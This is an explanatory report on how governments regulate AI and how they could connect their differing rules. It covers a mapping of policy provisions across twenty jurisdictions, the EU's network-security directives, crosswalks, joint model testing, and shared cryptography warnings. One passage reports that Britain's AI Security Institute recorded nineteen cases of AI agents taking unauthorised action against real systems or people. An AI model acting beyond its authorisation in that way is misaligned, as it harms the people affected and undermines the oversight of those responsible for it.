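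The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues records both the content of AI policies and their legal force. It covers four subjects, from assessing severe risks to reporting serious incidents. In June and July 2026 the researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and outside experts checked the findings.

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. They also recorded 205 absences, where a completed search found nothing on a subject. Without these records, a country with no rule would look the same as one that nobody had examined.

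They conclude that the jurisdictions have converged on the form of AI governance but not on how binding it is. Eleven of the twenty have at least one provision on each of the four subjects, but only five have more than one on each. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly.

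| Subject | What governments have written | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Provisions in sixteen jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the results to a named authority |
| Evaluation | 136 provisions in sixteen jurisdictions | Only six are in binding law, and 90 provide for self-assessment |
| Prohibitions | 127 prohibitions | 56% don't mention how anyone would detect a breach |
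| Incident reporting | 27 provisions | Only three set both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting |

Governments that address the same danger rarely use the same test for it. Four governments address loss of control over AI, for example, but a developer could satisfy any one of their tests and still fail the others. The UAE's ethics principles rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales looks for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code commits a developer not to proceed under certain conditions.

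This pattern fits both explanations. Decoupling seems plausible for evaluation, because eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. But a body without legal powers may still be useful. Over ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Such findings could persuade a developer to change a model, even though the institute can't order the change.

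Measures with weak legal force can still be effective. A Chilean expert told the researchers that companies at first resisted the national consumer agency's recommendation to be more open about AI, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. India's guidelines deliberately omit penalties from a proposed national database of AI incidents, because companies may report more if they don't fear punishment. Counting penalties would therefore be a poor way to judge either country's approach.

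The headline figure of 22% also needs care because the researchers generally made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can produce many more records than a short statute. If a government with ten binding provisions publishes guidance containing thirty recommendations, its binding share falls from 100% to 25%, though its law is as strict as before.

The study has other limits:

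- The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions to cover a wide range, so the results don't represent all middle powers.
- They based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete.
- They left out defence and national security, where some of the strictest security rules may be.
- They recorded what documents require, and have evidence of actual practice for only a few countries.

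It is also a working paper, and some of its statements conflict. According to the summary, no government outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But the detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement, so South Korea may be an exception.

### A European precedent

The EU has already tried letting governments turn a shared security goal into national duties. Its first directive on network and information security, from 2016, required member states to identify "operators of essential services" in seven sectors, including energy, banking and health. An operator qualified if its service was essential to society or the economy, depended on computer networks, and would suffer significant disruption from an incident. These operators had to manage their security risks and report serious incidents.

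The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)546* (2019) shows how unevenly the member states applied these criteria. They reported between 20 and 10,897 operators each, with an average of 633. If that average covers the 25 states that supplied numbers, it falls to about 205 when the state with the highest figure is excluded. Larger countries tended to have more operators, but population does not explain the gap, because the number of energy operators still ranged from 0.3 to 29 per million inhabitants.

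Member states also set different thresholds. Germany covered companies in the domain name system, which directs internet traffic to the right address, if they managed at least 250,000 domains. Poland's threshold was 100,000. A company with 150,000 domains would have had security duties in Poland but not in Germany.

Some of the variation was only in labels. Estonia listed electricity supply as a single service, while Bulgaria divided it into several. But there were also real gaps, and governments did little to close them. The directive required them to consult one another about operators active in more than one country, but only two did so comprehensively. Some regarded the operators' names as classified, and those that finished early found that others were not ready to talk.

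The European Commission credited the directive with prompting almost every member state to assess the risks to its critical services, so this was not simply decoupling. Governments acted on the shared goal but applied it to very different sets of companies.

The European Union's successor law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, removed most of this discretion. It automatically covers medium-sized and large companies in the listed sectors, and governments add certain smaller ones, such as those with a key role in society. It also set minimum rules for supervision and enforcement, which had varied as widely as the earlier law's scope.

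A uniform rule can cover companies it doesn't need to. A medium-sized business, for example, may generate too little electricity to matter to the grid. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would therefore exclude electricity producers with a total capacity of 1 megawatt or less. It would also introduce "maximum harmonisation" for some detailed security measures, which would stop member states from adding stricter versions of their own.

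Although the EU had a common legislature, a court and a Commission that could demand missing data from governments, it needed a second law to make the scope reasonably uniform. The OECD has no comparable powers over the governments that accepted Principle 1.4. Differences among the twenty middle powers are therefore to be expected, even if all of them were sincere.

### What can join different regimes

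Governments can connect their rules without making them identical. Four methods require different amounts of common ground.

| Method | What must be common | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | The terms, the measures and preferably the way to check them | Whether anyone has to follow the standard, and the penalty |
| Crosswalk | Requirements precise enough to compare | Wording, structure and legal force |
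| Joint testing | The version of the model, the tasks, the settings and the scoring | What each government does with the result |
| Mutual recognition | A level of protection that both sides accept, and trust in each other's assessors | The text of the rules and who carries out the assessment |

The same technical standard can be voluntary in one country and mandatory in another. A British company can follow ETSI's AI security standard because a customer asks for it, and another government could write that standard into law. Shared terms also help. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system.

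Governments that agree on what counts as AI can still disagree about which models need the strictest rules. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or related terms in 17 jurisdictions, 15 of which rely on a description of the model or its output. Two governments with different compute thresholds could negotiate a common number, but descriptions are much harder to align because officials may read them differently.

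A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. In 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A crosswalk doesn't change any law, but a company can use it to avoid collecting the same evidence twice.

Suppose a developer has kept a record of the web pages it copied, as the British code recommends. A table comparing the British code with other rules could list this record as useful evidence of measures against data poisoning under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. The table should show only a partial match with the Chinese standard, because a Chinese provider must also check its training data for forbidden content. If the table labelled both the British and Chinese rules just "data requirements", the developer might wrongly assume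 that it met the Chinese standard.

In joint testing, institutes from several countries test the same model and compare results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first exercise in 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1. The results depend heavily on the test settings. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task and one institute allows a single attempt, the model will succeed about 20% of the time. If another institute allows five independent attempts, the model will succeed at least once about 67% of the time. Officials who compared these numbers without knowing the settings would wrongly conclude that the institutes had tested two very different models.

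Governments can respond differently to the same test result. The British institute could advise a developer to fix a dangerous model, while the AI Office could require the fix. Schwab and colleagues point out that a country without such powers could share its findings with the AI Office and benefit from the EU's powers. The disadvantage is that the partner with more money and staff tends to choose what to test and how.

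Mutual recognition goes furthest, because one government accepts another's tests or certificates as proof that its own rules are met. Singapore and Finland have recognised each other's security labels for consumer devices since 2021. Both schemes draw on the same ETSI standard, so officials could compare them directly. The European Union uses a related idea in NIS2, under which a company follows its sector's own law instead if that law's requirements are "at least equivalent in effect".

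For frontier AI, recognition would probably have to be partial. The AI Office might accept an Illinois auditor's findings on who can access a developer's weights, but it could hardly accept the same audit as proof that the developer had dealt with large-scale manipulation, which the Illinois law does not cover. Recognition also gives companies a reason to choose the most lenient assessor, so each government needs a way to check the other's assessors and to withdraw its acceptance.

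### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Governments can also share a finding when they have no common rule. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first, and they did not publish the names of the algorithms or how they found the weaknesses. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

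Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The two companies said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards. American officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, the news site The Record reported.

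The two governments needed very little common law for this. They had to define each algorithm the same way, and the British needed enough detail to judge the discovery, but the governments did not have to agree on whether AI developers should face binding rules. The practical response can also take different legal forms. The American agency urged networks to move faster, while the European Commission had already proposed in January requiring every member state to adopt a policy on moving to post-quantum cryptography.

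This is agreement on practice in Sunstein's sense, but it is an unusually easy case. Countries rely on much of the same cryptography, so a weakness threatens all of them. Mathematicians can also check a flaw in an algorithm far more conclusively than officials can judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so the case is poor evidence that American officials would brief Brazil or India as readily, and a government that isn't briefed can't verify a weakness in an unnamed algorithm.

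The sharing also began when two companies came forward. The incident-reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 don't clearly cover a discovery that hasn't hurt anyone, so a less cooperative developer might have kept a similar finding to itself. The two governments would then have had nothing to share.

### Gaps, costs and experiments

Different rules can leave gaps that attackers use. One reason the European Union gave for replacing the 2016 directive was that poor security requirements in one member state could weaken security in others. If a hospital in a strict country buys an AI system from a supplier in a lenient one, the hospital's patients depend partly on the lenient country's rules.

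Different requirements also make companies pay for the same work more than once. In an invented example, a security test of a model costs €200,000 and the paperwork for each government costs €30,000. If six governments accept one test, the developer pays €380,000. If each requires its own test, the developer pays €1.38 million. For a company with €5 million in revenue, the bill would rise from about 8% of revenue to 28%, while for one with €2 billion it would stay below 0.1%.

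Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that companies build their own compliance systems while they wait for official guidance, and that these systems are expensive to unify later. Governments could reduce duplicate compliance work without changing how strict their rules are. The OECD has proposed a common format for AI incident reports with 29 criteria, and the European Commission wants companies to report cyber incidents through a single entry point. A developer could then describe an incident once, even if several authorities had different powers to respond.

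Relocation is a less certain harm, because a developer that moved to the country with the lightest rules would still have to follow the EU's AI Act unless it also gave up its European customers. Rules that depend on where a company is based are easier to escape by moving.

Despite these harms, Fritz and Giardini (2024) suggest in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* that governments could learn from one another's approaches and regulate AI more effectively. This is a serious argument while so little is known about which defences work. If every government had adopted the same rule in 2023, a mistake in it would have affected everyone, and there would have been no alternative to compare it with.

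Different laws don't automatically make a good experiment. From 2028 Illinois will require outside audits, while California will leave them optional. Comparing the two states may not show whether audits improve security, because the same few developers fall under both laws. If an Illinois auditor makes a company fix its access controls, the model weights become safer in California too, and the comparison shows no difference even though the audit worked.

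The method suits banks and hospitals better, because many of them operate in only one country. Financial supervisors in India and South Korea, for instance, could compare how often attackers manipulate banks' AI models under each country's guidelines. They would need to count incidents the same way and receive reports of them from banks. The Reserve Bank of India's June draft would not require banks to send those reports.
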